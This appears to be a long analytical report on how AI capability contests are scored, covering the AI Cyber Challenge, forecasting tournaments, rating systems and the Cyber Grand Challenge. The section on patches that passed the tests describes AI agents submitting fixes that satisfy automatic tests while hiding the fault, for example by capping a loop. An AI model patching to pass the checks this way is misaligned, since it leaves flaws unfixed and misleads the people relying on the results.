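| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | −0.1 | 135.9 |
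| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | −0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | −1.1 | 9.6 |

Team Atlanta would have won under almost any rule, but second place depended on the accuracy multiplier. Theori led Trail of Bits 227.0 to 220.0 before penalties and trailed 210.7 to 219.4 after them. Second prize was $3 million and third prize $1.5 million, so the penalty cost Theori $1.5 million.

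Theori lost most of its accuracy on patches. Of the 63 that counted, about 20 were accurate, and most of the inaccurate ones came in bursts on one or two challenges. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its system generated patches in parallel without properly removing duplicates. Those duplicates would be a nuisance to a developer, but they are little evidence of whether the system could repair flaws. Theori had about as many accurate patches as Trail of Bits, which had 19.

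A harsher rule would have changed the prizes again. If the organisers had multiplied each team's score by its overall share of correct submissions, Theori, at 44%, would have had about 101 points, and Shellphish, with about 129, would have taken third prize. The teams might have behaved differently under that rule, but the calculation shows that the order of the middle teams depended heavily on how much DARPA penalised errors.

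The order also depended on the value of a proof. On proofs alone, 42-b3yond-6ug comes second instead of sixth.

### Systems that stopped working

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but Trail of Bits hardly scored after the third phase, nor did Theori after the fourth. The most likely cause is a Wireshark challenge in the third phase. Its 47 test programs were about 21 gigabytes each, so building them all took roughly a terabyte of disk space. A system that didn't delete files it no longer needed could run out of space and crash.

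Other teams had different faults. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a bug in how its system submitted work. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Shellphish set its language model budget incorrectly. Even Team Atlanta's system failed, without any warning, on every challenge built from Apache POI, a Java library for office documents. Seven of the planted flaws were in that library.

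The scores therefore measure how reliably each system ran as well as what it could do. A system that can solve 60% of the tasks but runs for only half of the contest may solve 30%, and finish behind a system that can solve 40% and runs throughout. The second system is the better choice as a product, but the first is more worrying to somebody estimating what AI can do, because its developers may be able to fix a problem like a full disk in a day.

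Team Atlanta recalls feeling more relief than excitement at winning, because the long unattended run had demanded extreme reliability. DARPA reasonably tested for this, since it wanted tools people could use. But an organiser who also wants to measure capability could let teams restart crashed systems after the official run, and then publish a second score.

Spending is hard to interpret for the same reason. Teams that spent more on language models generally scored higher, with only Theori and Fuzzing Brain out of order. More use of the models may have helped, but a system that crashes also stops both scoring points and spending money.

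### How far basic tools would have gone

Because crashes hid so much, Zhang and colleagues tried some simpler tools on the 63 planted flaws after the contest. They searched for flaws by fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. For repairs, they gave two AI agents, Claude Code and a minimal search-and-patch agent called MultiRetrieval, an input that triggered each flaw. Each tool had three runs, and a flaw counted as solved if any run succeeded.

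Fuzzing found 34 of the flaws, MultiRetrieval repaired 31, and Claude Code repaired 33. A single basic technique was thus enough for roughly half of the contest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system applying these techniques reliably would have ranked in the top three.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose such a system proved the 34 flaws, patched 20 of them, and worked fast enough to earn 90% of the full points. It would get about 61 points for proofs, 108 for patches and 72 for bundles, a total of 241, which would have beaten Trail of Bits.

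Calling these tools "basic" slightly understates them. The fuzzing took 8,906 processor-hours, and both the fuzzer and MultiRetrieval came from the system built by Team Atlanta, to which the study's director, Taesoo Kim, belonged. The tools also ran in a laboratory, where nobody had to keep dozens of challenges going at once. The finalists found that the hard part was applying such tools reliably for six days.

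The finalists found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed, including 15 in challenges that included a recent code change. Language models could read the change and write an input that reached the flaw, even when the input had to follow a complicated file format or pass through compression first. Fuzzing rarely produces such inputs by chance. It found only 4 of 23 flaws in Java, compared with 30 of 40 in C.

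Nine of the flaws that at least one basic agent could repair were not patched by any finalist. Team Atlanta missed one of them because it limited its system to 30 minutes per flaw so that it could work on all the challenges, and building Wireshark used up most of that time. MultiRetrieval, one of the team's patching agents, repaired the same flaw when it had enough time.

All these results come from models available in 2025. Zhang and colleagues cite Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in early 2026, as a sign that models have since become much better at finding and repairing flaws.

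### Patches that passed the tests but were wrong

The repair counts for the two basic agents would have been much higher if Zhang and colleagues had relied on automatic tests. Those tests checked that the patched software could be built, that the known input no longer crashed it, and that its normal functions still worked. Two experts then read the patches that had passed:

| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed the tests | Wrong on manual review | Correct |
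|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |

The agents repaired 90% and 84% of the planted flaws according to the tests, but 49% and 52% according to the experts' manual review. The review also reversed the order of the two agents, although a difference of two flaws is too small to show which is better.

Many of the wrong patches hid the symptom. For example, when a program got stuck in an infinite loop, an agent would often cap the number of repetitions and leave the faulty loop in place. Other patches closed only one of several routes to a flaw. Some changed what the software did in ways the tests didn't cover. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. Another introduced a memory leak.

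An automatic test can show that a patch stops a particular crash, but not that a developer should accept the patch. The patch scores in the AI Cyber Challenge therefore probably overstate how many flaws the systems properly repaired. The error rate among accepted patches may have been lower than 38%, because the contest tested each patch against proofs from every team. But teams also had a reason to build systems that satisfied the tests, which may have raised the rate.

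Zhang and colleagues estimate that 16–21% of the patches from the more accurate finalists were wrong, but these figures seem to be the share of Team Atlanta's and Trail of Bits' patches that the contest's own scoring marked as inaccurate. That share includes surplus patches, which may have been correct, and excludes incorrect patches that the scoring accepted, so it isn't comparable with the 38–46% from manual review.

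Checking patches by hand is slow, but a large contest can afford it. Reviewing each agent's patches took one person-week, while the models cost $222 for MultiRetrieval and $120 for Claude Code. The seven finalists had about 99 accurate patches between them, so a similar review would take perhaps two person-weeks, which is very little for a contest with $8.5 million in prizes. A smaller contest could review a random sample. If the true error rate were 40%, a sample of 50 patches would usually give an estimate within 14 percentage points of it.

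### Why the published totals differ

At the ceremony on 8 August 2025, DARPA said the organisers had planted 70 flaws. It later corrected the number to 63 in an editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The numbers found and patched stayed the same, so the percentages rose:

| | As first announced | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 70 | 63 |
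| Found by at least one team | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |

The corrected article still contains two errors. It refers to "63 challenges", but 63 was the number of planted flaws. It also says the teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified. They patched 43, which is 80% of the 54 they found and 68% of all those planted.

This affects the comparison with the semifinal, where the teams found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%), the percentages DARPA usually quotes. The semifinal teams patched 68% of the flaws they found, compared with 80% in the final, so most of the improvement was in finding flaws. Even that improvement may be weaker evidence about the technology than it seems, because the final had different tasks and newer models. Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* also describes massive increases in time, computing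 power and AI budget.

The totals for unplanted flaws differ too. DARPA counted 18, 6 in C and 12 in Java, with patches for 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues counted 25, 10 in C and 15 in Java, with patches for 12. DARPA announced its figure while it was still reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers, whereas Zhang and colleagues worked from the contest's database afterwards. The later count is probably more complete, though the two may also have used different rules for what counts as a separate flaw.

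Neither number measures how serious the flaws were. In the later count, 14 of the 15 Java flaws made the software run out of memory or stack space, which it needs to keep track of nested operations. An attacker might use such a flaw to shut down a service, which can do real damage but is usually less dangerous than taking control of the machine.

### What the $152 per task covers

DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per competition task and compared it with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides define the figure more precisely as the cost of one successful proof, patch, report assessment or bundle. The seven teams spent about $359,000 during the final, $82,000 of it on language models and the rest on computing.

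Dividing $359,000 by $152 implies about 2,360 successes. But only about 430 submissions were accurate for scoring purposes, according to the counts in Zhang and colleagues, so the $152 average probably includes repeated proofs of the same flaws. Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. The average rises to about $835 if only the 430 accurate submissions are included.

Companies pay a bug bounty only for the first report of a flaw, so the closest equivalent in the contest is the cost per distinct flaw. Together, the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and spent about $6,600 per flaw. This overestimates the cost for a single system, because seven teams were paying to find many of the same flaws.

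The cost to one team of each accurate patch is more useful:

| Team | Spending in the final | Accurate patches | Cost per accurate patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theori | $31,800 | 20 | About $1,600 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | 19 | About $2,100 |
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | 31 | About $3,300 |

These figures include spending on proofs, bundles and failed attempts, but not the two years of work to build the systems, so they are closer to the cost of using such a system than of creating one.

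### What the organisers changed, and what they could still improve

DARPA revised its rules repeatedly. It published a first version of the *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) for comment in December 2023 and updated it the following March. The semifinal exposed a problem with requiring teams to prove a flaw to get credit for repairing it, so the final dropped that rule. Adapting a system to each new project had also taken a lot of engineering, so the final used the common format of OSS-Fuzz, an existing service for testing open-source software.

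The scoring formula also changed between the semifinal and the final. In the semifinal, a system earned a higher multiplier for handling many types of flaw and several programming languages, as Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) describes. The final's formula has no such multiplier, so variety raises a system's score only through the flaws it finds and repairs.

With seven teams left instead of 42, the organisers could give each team its own budget and let it manage its own cloud computers. Between April and June 2025 they also held three unscored practice rounds with separate challenges, which gave both the teams and the organisers a chance to find faults in their own systems. DARPA issued its last revision of the rules on 6 June, twenty days before the scored round.

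Practice didn't prevent the crashes, however. A future organiser should probably run at least one rehearsal as long as the real contest, with a project as large as the contest's biggest.

The organisers designed their records for live monitoring and scoring, and teams chose which data to upload, so nobody can say for certain why Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring. Nor can anyone be certain whether a system that missed a flaw was unable to find it or never tried. Zhang and colleagues recommend that systems save their intermediate results, the reasons for their decisions, and snapshots of the machines they run on.

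They also recommend that organisers enter simple systems of their own. A fuzzer combined with a basic patching agent would have shown during the final how many points were easy to get. If this system had also crashed on Wireshark, the organisers would have known that the challenge was causing trouble even for simple designs. They could also rerun the system the next year, as CASP does with older programs, to check whether the tasks had become easier.

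## Scoring forecasts

A forecasting tournament is simpler to score than the AI Cyber Challenge, in which DARPA had to decide how many points a patch was worth and rely on automatic tests to judge whether it was right. Once the outcomes of a forecasting tournament are known, a formula turns each entrant's probabilities into a score.

Such tournaments suit capability measurement because people and machines can answer the same questions and, as in other blind prediction contests, nobody can have trained on the answers. Metaculus (2026), which runs a forecasting platform, also claims that FutureEval, its benchmark for AI forecasters, avoids saturation because the questions can keep getting harder. This is only partly true, because some events are close to coin flips however much anyone knows. A harder question may just be less predictable, and then it won't separate good forecasters from excellent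 ones.

Developers can test a model on past events instead of waiting for outcomes, but the answers may leak to the model. Metaculus (2026) reviewed several claims, based on such tests, that AI had matched the best human forecasters, and found none conclusive. In one test of 177 past questions, a model had a lower error than the human crowd (0.0934 versus 0.0952), but only after a statistical correction that wasn't applied to the crowd's forecasts. Without it, the model's error was 0.0999. The model's searches may also have returned articles written after the events.

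### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a fair die to show that this fails when a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. Under that rule, someone who knows that a six has a one-in-six chance would average 0.72 by reporting 17%, but 0.80 by reporting 5%.

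The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is a proper rule. Let *q* be the reported probability, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the squared error (*y* − *q*)², so lower is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* expects a score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the same whatever the forecaster reports. The other term, (*q* − *p*)², is the expected penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only if *q* = *p*.

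The same equation holds if *p* is the event's true probability instead of the forecaster's belief. Nobody learns the true probability, but *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for every entrant, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) points out that differences in score therefore show who is more accurate, given enough questions.

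The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better and a perfect forecast scores 0. It is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If an event fails to happen, reporting 99.9% instead of 99% worsens the Brier score only slightly, from 0.980 to 0.998, but lowers the logarithmic score from −4.6 to −6.9. Metaculus chose the logarithmic score because it wants good forecasts of rare, important events.

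Proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasters differently. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who report 0.9 and 0.51 for an event with a true probability of 0.7. The 0.51 forecast has the better expected Brier score, but the 0.9 forecast has the better expected score under the spherical rule, which is also proper. Organisers should therefore announce the rule before anyone enters.

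### How a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Most entrants want to win rather than maximize their expected score, so honest reporting may not be their best strategy.

Suppose eleven people forecast one event, and the best Brier score takes the prize. Ten of them report 0.6. The eleventh also believes 0.6 and has to decide what to report:

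| Report | Chance of the prize | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 9% (an equal share among eleven) | 0.2400 |
| 0.61 | 60% | 0.2401 |
| 0.70 | 60% | 0.2500 |

A forecast slightly above 0.6 wins outright if the event happens. Exaggerating this way makes a forecaster more than six times as likely to win and barely lowers expected accuracy. Here 0.61 is enough, but a forecaster who suspects that others will also exaggerate has a reason to report 0.7 or higher.

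The best forecaster may have no chance of winning without lying. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice can win only by reporting a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1.

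Kaggle holds an annual contest to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. His win is therefore some evidence of skill at contests as well as skill at predicting basketball.

Witkowski and colleagues credit Lichtendahl and Winkler with the standard analysis, published in 2007, of two forecasters who care about both their score and their rank. Such forecasters typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. A later paper by Lichtendahl and others found that, under certain assumptions, a simple average of these exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts, because simple averaging tends to produce forecasts that are too cautious. But an organiser who wants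 to measure each entrant's skill needs honest reports.

### Designs that restore honesty, and what they cost

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner, honesty cannot always be strictly the best choice. A forecaster can report infinitely many different probabilities, but there are only finitely many ways the prize can turn out, so some changes to a report make no difference to the chance of winning. They therefore use a lottery, in which a better score buys a better chance. With *n* forecasters, each wins with probability

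(1/*n*) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. Forecasters can't affect their rivals' scores, so the way to maximise this chance is to maximise their own expected score, which means being honest. In the example with eleven forecasters, honesty gives a 9.09% chance of the prize and reporting 0.7 gives 9.00%.

The lottery often gives the prize to the wrong person. With *n* forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster among eleven would lose at least 82% of the time. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster is then almost certain to win if there are enough events, but the number needed can be very large. If one perfect forecaster competes against 99 who are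 always completely wrong, then after 100 events the perfect forecaster has won two lotteries on average and each of the others about one, but it is quite likely that one of the 99 has won four.

Frongillo and colleagues reduce the number of events needed by accepting reports that are only nearly honest. Their design picks each forecaster with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *η* × total score. If *η* is small, one forecast barely changes anyone's chances, so forecasters gain little by exaggerating, and no sensible report differs from the forecaster's belief by more than 4*η*.

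They also give formulas for how many events are enough to guarantee a good choice. The table applies these formulas, requiring that the winner's average squared error, measured against the true probabilities, be within 0.1 of the best entrant's with 95% probability:

| Design | Are reports honest? | Events for 100 entrants | Events for 1,000 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best total score wins | Often not; the figures assume they are | 1,500 | 2,000 |
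| One lottery per event | Yes, if entrants regard the events as independent | 444,000 | 5.6 million |
| Frongillo and colleagues' design | To within 0.01 | 166,000 | 212,000 |

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and a real contest might need far fewer. But the standard is lenient. A winner who was wrong by 0.3 on every question would meet it, even if a perfect forecaster had also competed. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 would multiply every figure by 100.

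With a few hundred questions, Frongillo and colleagues' design picks the winner almost at random. At the setting used in the table, an entrant who beat a rival by 0.1 on each of 300 questions would be only 8% more likely than that rival to win the prize.

All the figures assume independent events, though *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) extends the second approach to events that are related in blocks. Witkowski and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, no honest design can reliably favour the better forecaster as measured by a score with no lower limit, such as the logarithmic score. To use such a score, an organiser would have to cap the probabilities that entrants can report.

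For tournaments of ordinary size, it is more practical to pay every entrant according to their score. Organisers rarely do this because, according to Witkowski and colleagues, one large prize attracts more publicity and is easier to administer. An AI company that wants to advertise a first place has a reason to exaggerate its forecasts whatever the organiser pays.

### How Metaculus scores its entrants

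Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by their total Peer score, which compares each forecaster's logarithmic score on a question with the average of everyone else's and multiplies the difference by 100. Suppose an event happens after three people gave it 80%, 60% and 50%. Their logarithmic scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −0.69, and their Peer scores are about +38, −5 and −33. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. Because they measure accuracy relative to the other entrants, a bot that averages 15 against other bots isn't necessarily as accurate as a person who averages 15 against people.

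Each entrant's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total score, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Metaculus calls this rule "essentially proper" if there are enough independent questions. Squaring rewards luck to some extent, because the expected square of a total is its mean squared plus its variance. For an entrant who averages 20 points a question with a standard deviation of 30, roughly the figures for a leading bot in 2026, the variance adds less than 5% to the squared mean over fifty questions. For an entrant who averages 5 points with the same standard deviation, it adds about 70%. Weaker entrants therefore have a much stronger incentive to gamble than the leaders do.

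A skipped question scores 0, the same as an average forecast. Specialists can therefore skip questions on which they expect to do worse than average, while an entrant who usually beats the average gains from answering every question.

In most tournaments, Metaculus averages an entrant's score over the whole time a question is open, counting the time before their first forecast as zero. Someone who joins halfway through and averages +20 from then on gets +10. Each forecast stands until the entrant changes it, so people who don't react to news keep losing points on a forecast they may no longer believe. If a question resolves early, the remaining time also counts as zero. Otherwise entrants could gain points by starting near 100% on any question that can resolve early only if the answer is yes.

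Metaculus wants forecasters to update often because its readers want current forecasts. It admits that this makes good judgement harder to measure, since forecasters can lose points for lacking the time to update. Its alternative "spot" score counts only the forecast standing at one chosen moment.

### Whether answering everything helps a machine

A bot can answer every question within minutes of its opening and check the news all night. Suppose a person averages 20 points on 25 of a tournament's 50 questions, and a bot averages 12 on all 50. The bot wins on total points, 600 to 500, even though the person averaged more per question answered.

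The record of Metaculus's own bots in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to people and machines, shows how much participation matters:

| Cup | Rank among all entrants | Rank among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The bot's rank is the same in both columns, so everyone who beat it had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. It finished in the top 3% of 1,130 entrants, but most of them never had a realistic chance. Among the 54 who took part fully, it ranked in the lower half.

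Answering more questions helps a bot beat casual entrants, but it can't explain much of a win over people who also answered nearly everything. Such a win might owe more to constant updating. To separate the effect of updating from that of judgement, an organiser could rescore the leading entrants on the questions they all answered, using the forecasts they held at a single moment.

Ranking by total score can also count against a bot that answers fewer questions. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with individual bots on 99 shared questions, and nine of the professionals finished above every bot. Preseen-Chestnut, a bot that answered only 71 questions, came 15th, although its average of 23.2 points was higher than those of six professionals. The 95% confidence interval for that average ran from 11 to 35, so the bot may just have been lucky. Metaculus says it ranks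 by total because a high average can come from luck. When it first tried ranking its users by average score, the leaders had answered fewer than five questions.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Since 2024 Metaculus has matched a team of bots against a team of Pros on the same questions. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots, 111 of them from outside developers, who competed for $50,000 over 297 scored questions. Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions that the Pros didn't see, took the top ten as the bot team, and compared the two teams on the other 99. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

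The comparison uses 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened. Negative scores mean that the Pros did better:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
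| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

If the Pros gave a 60% chance to an event that happened, a score of −20 is like having given it 49%, and a score of −1.25 is like having given it a little over 59%.

Metaculus headed its analysis with the claim that the Pros had beaten the bots but the gap was nearly gone. It also warned that the remaining gap was not statistically significant, but that this didn't prove a tie. If the spread of results stayed the same, narrowing the margin of error to 1.25 points would take about 830 shared questions, or more than eight such seasons.

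The improvement since 2025 is much clearer than the winner in 2026, because the last two confidence intervals don't overlap. Easier questions could also have brought the teams' scores closer together, since forecasts are similar when an outcome is nearly certain, but the bots seem to have improved too. Metaculus runs its own simple bots with nearly the same prompt each season. Its bot built on OpenAI's o3 model finished second of 96 in spring 2025, but a version of it finished outside the top 20 a year later. Part of that drop may come from o3's increasingly outdated knowledge, but newer entrants had clearly overtaken it.

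The tournament also draws out more capability than a standard test does. FutureEval's separate leaderboard gives every model the same prompt, and in February Metaculus used it to project that AI would overtake the Pros around mid-2027. By April, the best bots from outside developers had almost caught up with the Pros. Both their harnesses and newer models contributed. All ten of the top outside bots whose makers answered a survey used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine used GPT-5.4, whereas Metaculus's best simple bot ran on GPT-5.1 and finished 18th.

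The Pros and the bots worked under different conditions. The Pros had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots had to answer in the last hour and a half, which gave them slightly fresher news but very little time. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots so they couldn't copy them.

### The first AI win in the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The winning bot's owner, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The bot beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

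The newspaper reports "hundreds of entrants" but doesn't give scores, margins or the number of questions. If participation was similar to that in earlier Cups, only around fifty entrants answered most of the questions.

One Cup is probably too little evidence to conclude that Liang's bot was the best forecaster. In the spring comparison with the Pros, the leading bot's average Peer score had a margin of error of about 6 points after 94 questions, nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst Pros. The Cup averages scores over time, so its margin may differ somewhat, but unless it had far more than 94 questions, the order of the top five could easily be due to luck.

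Three AI systems in the top five is better evidence than one winner, and the change wasn't sudden. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) reports that the startup Preseen came third in the spring Cup and that AI systems held five of the top ten places partway through the summer one. Its author, who works with Preseen and so had reason to claim more, fairly described such results as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

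The Cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and some of them probably use AI. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on an older model made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate. The human baseline may therefore include a good deal of help from AI.

The questions also cover only about four months. Governments and companies often need forecasts over several years, or want to know how a policy would change an outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them. That test was about a year old, and the experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement but thought that AI was still worse than the best human forecasters.

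## Ranking entrants by direct play

Entrants in a game or an attack-and-defence contest are judged against each other, rather than against events as in a forecasting tournament. The other entrants set the difficulty, so the test gets harder as the field improves, and it has no fixed maximum because a stronger opponent can always enter. Opponents also probe for weaknesses that the organiser did not think to test. In one contest between security programs, a team planted a fake flaw in its own software, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. A fixed set of puzzles would probably not have tested whether those programs could recognise a fake flaw.

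The disadvantage is that a score depends on who else enters. A chess player who wins 80% of games at a school club would win far fewer at a national championship without playing any worse.

### The Elo and Bradley–Terry models

Rating systems try to correct for the strength of the opposition. The best known, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player one number. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score is

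1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

After each game, the system adds *K* × (actual score − expected score) to the player's rating, where *K* is a constant that the organiser chooses. With *K* = 20, a player rated 200 points above the opponent gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat.

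In the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, each entrant has a positive strength, and an entrant of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). If we define strength as 10^(rating/400), this is the same formula as Elo's. People usually update Elo ratings after each game, which suits players who improve. They usually fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once, so the order of the games doesn't matter, which suits AI models that stay the same throughout a contest. Public leaderboards on which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers use the same arithmetic, and have also been disputed.

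Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so a rating of 1,500 in one contest can't be compared with 1,500 in another unless some of the same entrants played in both. Ratings also need many games to be precise. After 100 games between two equal entrants, the margin of error on the difference between their ratings is still about 70 points either way. If one entrant wins every game, the Bradley–Terry estimate of its strength is infinite, so the contest has hit a ceiling and can't measure how far ahead the winner is.

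### Three entrants that beat each other in a circle

Both models assume one number per entrant is enough to predict results. Suppose A beats B in 90% of their games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. If each pair plays equally often, all three win half their games and get equal ratings. The ratings then predict that every game is a coin flip, although every game has a 90% favourite. More games won't help, because equal ratings are already the best fit either model can give.

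Things get worse when the field is uneven. Suppose two more teams enter with exact copies of C, and everyone plays everyone else equally often. B now does very well, because it beats all three copies, and A does badly, because it loses to them:

| Entrant | Share of games won | Rating compared with C |
|---|---|---|
| B | 70% | +120 |
| C and its two copies | 50% | 0 |
| A | 30% | −120 |

B's lead of about 240 points over A implies that B would win 80% of their games, but it wins 10%. Neither entrant has changed, and B has this lead only because two teams copied a third. This could easily happen in contests between AI systems, where many entries share a model. Organisers should therefore publish the full table of results between pairs, so that readers can immediately see any circle of entrants in which each beats the next.

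### Choosing who plays whom

In a round-robin, every entrant plays every other entrant. A knockout removes the loser of each match. The Swiss system, as chess players call it, pairs entrants with similar records in each round and eliminates nobody.

| Format | Games for 8 entrants | Games for 100 entrants | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 28 | 4,950 | One game per pair doesn't separate close entrants, and more games cost too much |
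| Knockout | 7 | 99 | One bad game removes the best entrant |
| Matched pairings | 12, in three rounds | 350, in seven rounds | Entrants face different opponents, so equal records may not mean equal strength |

Suppose that one of eight entrants is 200 points stronger than the other seven, who are all equal. In a knockout with single games, it has to win three in a row, and its chance of doing so is 0.76³, or 44%. A single round-robin takes four times as many games and raises that chance only to between 55% and 60%, with ties broken by lot. If the organiser instead used those 28 games for a knockout with best-of-five matches, the strongest entrant would have a 91% chance of winning each match and a 75% chance of winning the contest.

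A knockout can find a champion efficiently, but it measures the other entrants poorly because half the field plays only one match. If entrants beat each other in a circle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), the draw may decide who wins, and the results won't show this because most pairs never meet. A round-robin is better for measuring capability when games are quick and easy to run, as they are between programs.

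### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, the predecessor of the AI Cyber Challenge, was effectively a round-robin with everyone playing at once. More than 100 US organisations registered, according to Brumley (2018). Seven cyber reasoning systems reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016 and competed for more than eight hours without human help. DARPA (2016) announced prizes of $2 million for first place, $1 million for second and $750,000 for third.

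The organisers wrote 82 network services for the final and hid flaws in them. The services ran on a very simple operating system made for the contest, so the teams could concentrate on finding flaws. Each competing system could patch its own copy of each service while attacking its six rivals' copies. An attack succeeded if it took control of a crash in a specified way or leaked four bytes of secret data.

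The final had 96 rounds. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, who designed the scoring, explain that they multiplied three numbers for each service in each round:

- Availability ran from 0 to 1. It fell if a patch broke the service's functions or made it use too much time or memory.
- Security was 2 if no rival broke into the service, and 1 if any did.
- Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the system successfully attacked through that service.

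The contest then multiplied the result by 100. Price and colleagues chose to multiply rather than add because they wanted a system to need all three skills. These are some of the possible scores for one service in one round:

| What happens | Score |
|---|---|
| The service works, nobody breaks in, and the system breaks into all six rivals | 400 |
| The service works, nobody breaks in, and the system breaks into two rivals | 267 |
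| The system does nothing, and nobody breaks in | 200 |
| The system does nothing, and a rival breaks in | 100 |
| The system is installing a patch | 0 |

The score of zero for installing a patch represented the downtime of taking a real service offline. During that round, rivals could download the patched version and look for remaining flaws.

### Why leaving a service unpatched could pay

A system lost 200 points for patching a service that nobody was attacking and 100 points for each round in which a rival broke in. So a precautionary patch was worthwhile only if it prevented more than two rounds of successful attacks. Most patches prevented none, because the seven systems together successfully attacked only 20 of the 82 services.

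*The Only Winning Move* (fuzyll, 2016) adds up the round-by-round data that DARPA released. The totals imply that somebody broke into a service in 259 of the 1,422 cases in which a service was in play for a round. Perfect patches for every service could therefore have saved a team at most 25,900 points, and installing them would have lost it about 16,400. The largest possible net gain was about 9,500 points, less than 4% of the winner's score.

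*Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes Mechanical Phish, the system that came third. It patched services whether or not anyone was attacking them, because the team had guessed that rivals would break into about 70% of them. It produced patches for 78 services but had to withdraw 17, ten because they broke the service and seven because they slowed it down too much. The team estimates that it lost about 17,000 points from installing patches alone.

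It also recalculated its score under other strategies:

| Strategy for Mechanical Phish | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch nearly everything, as it did | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch a service only after attacking rivals through it | 271,506 | 1st |
| Never patch and never attack | 255,678 | 3rd |

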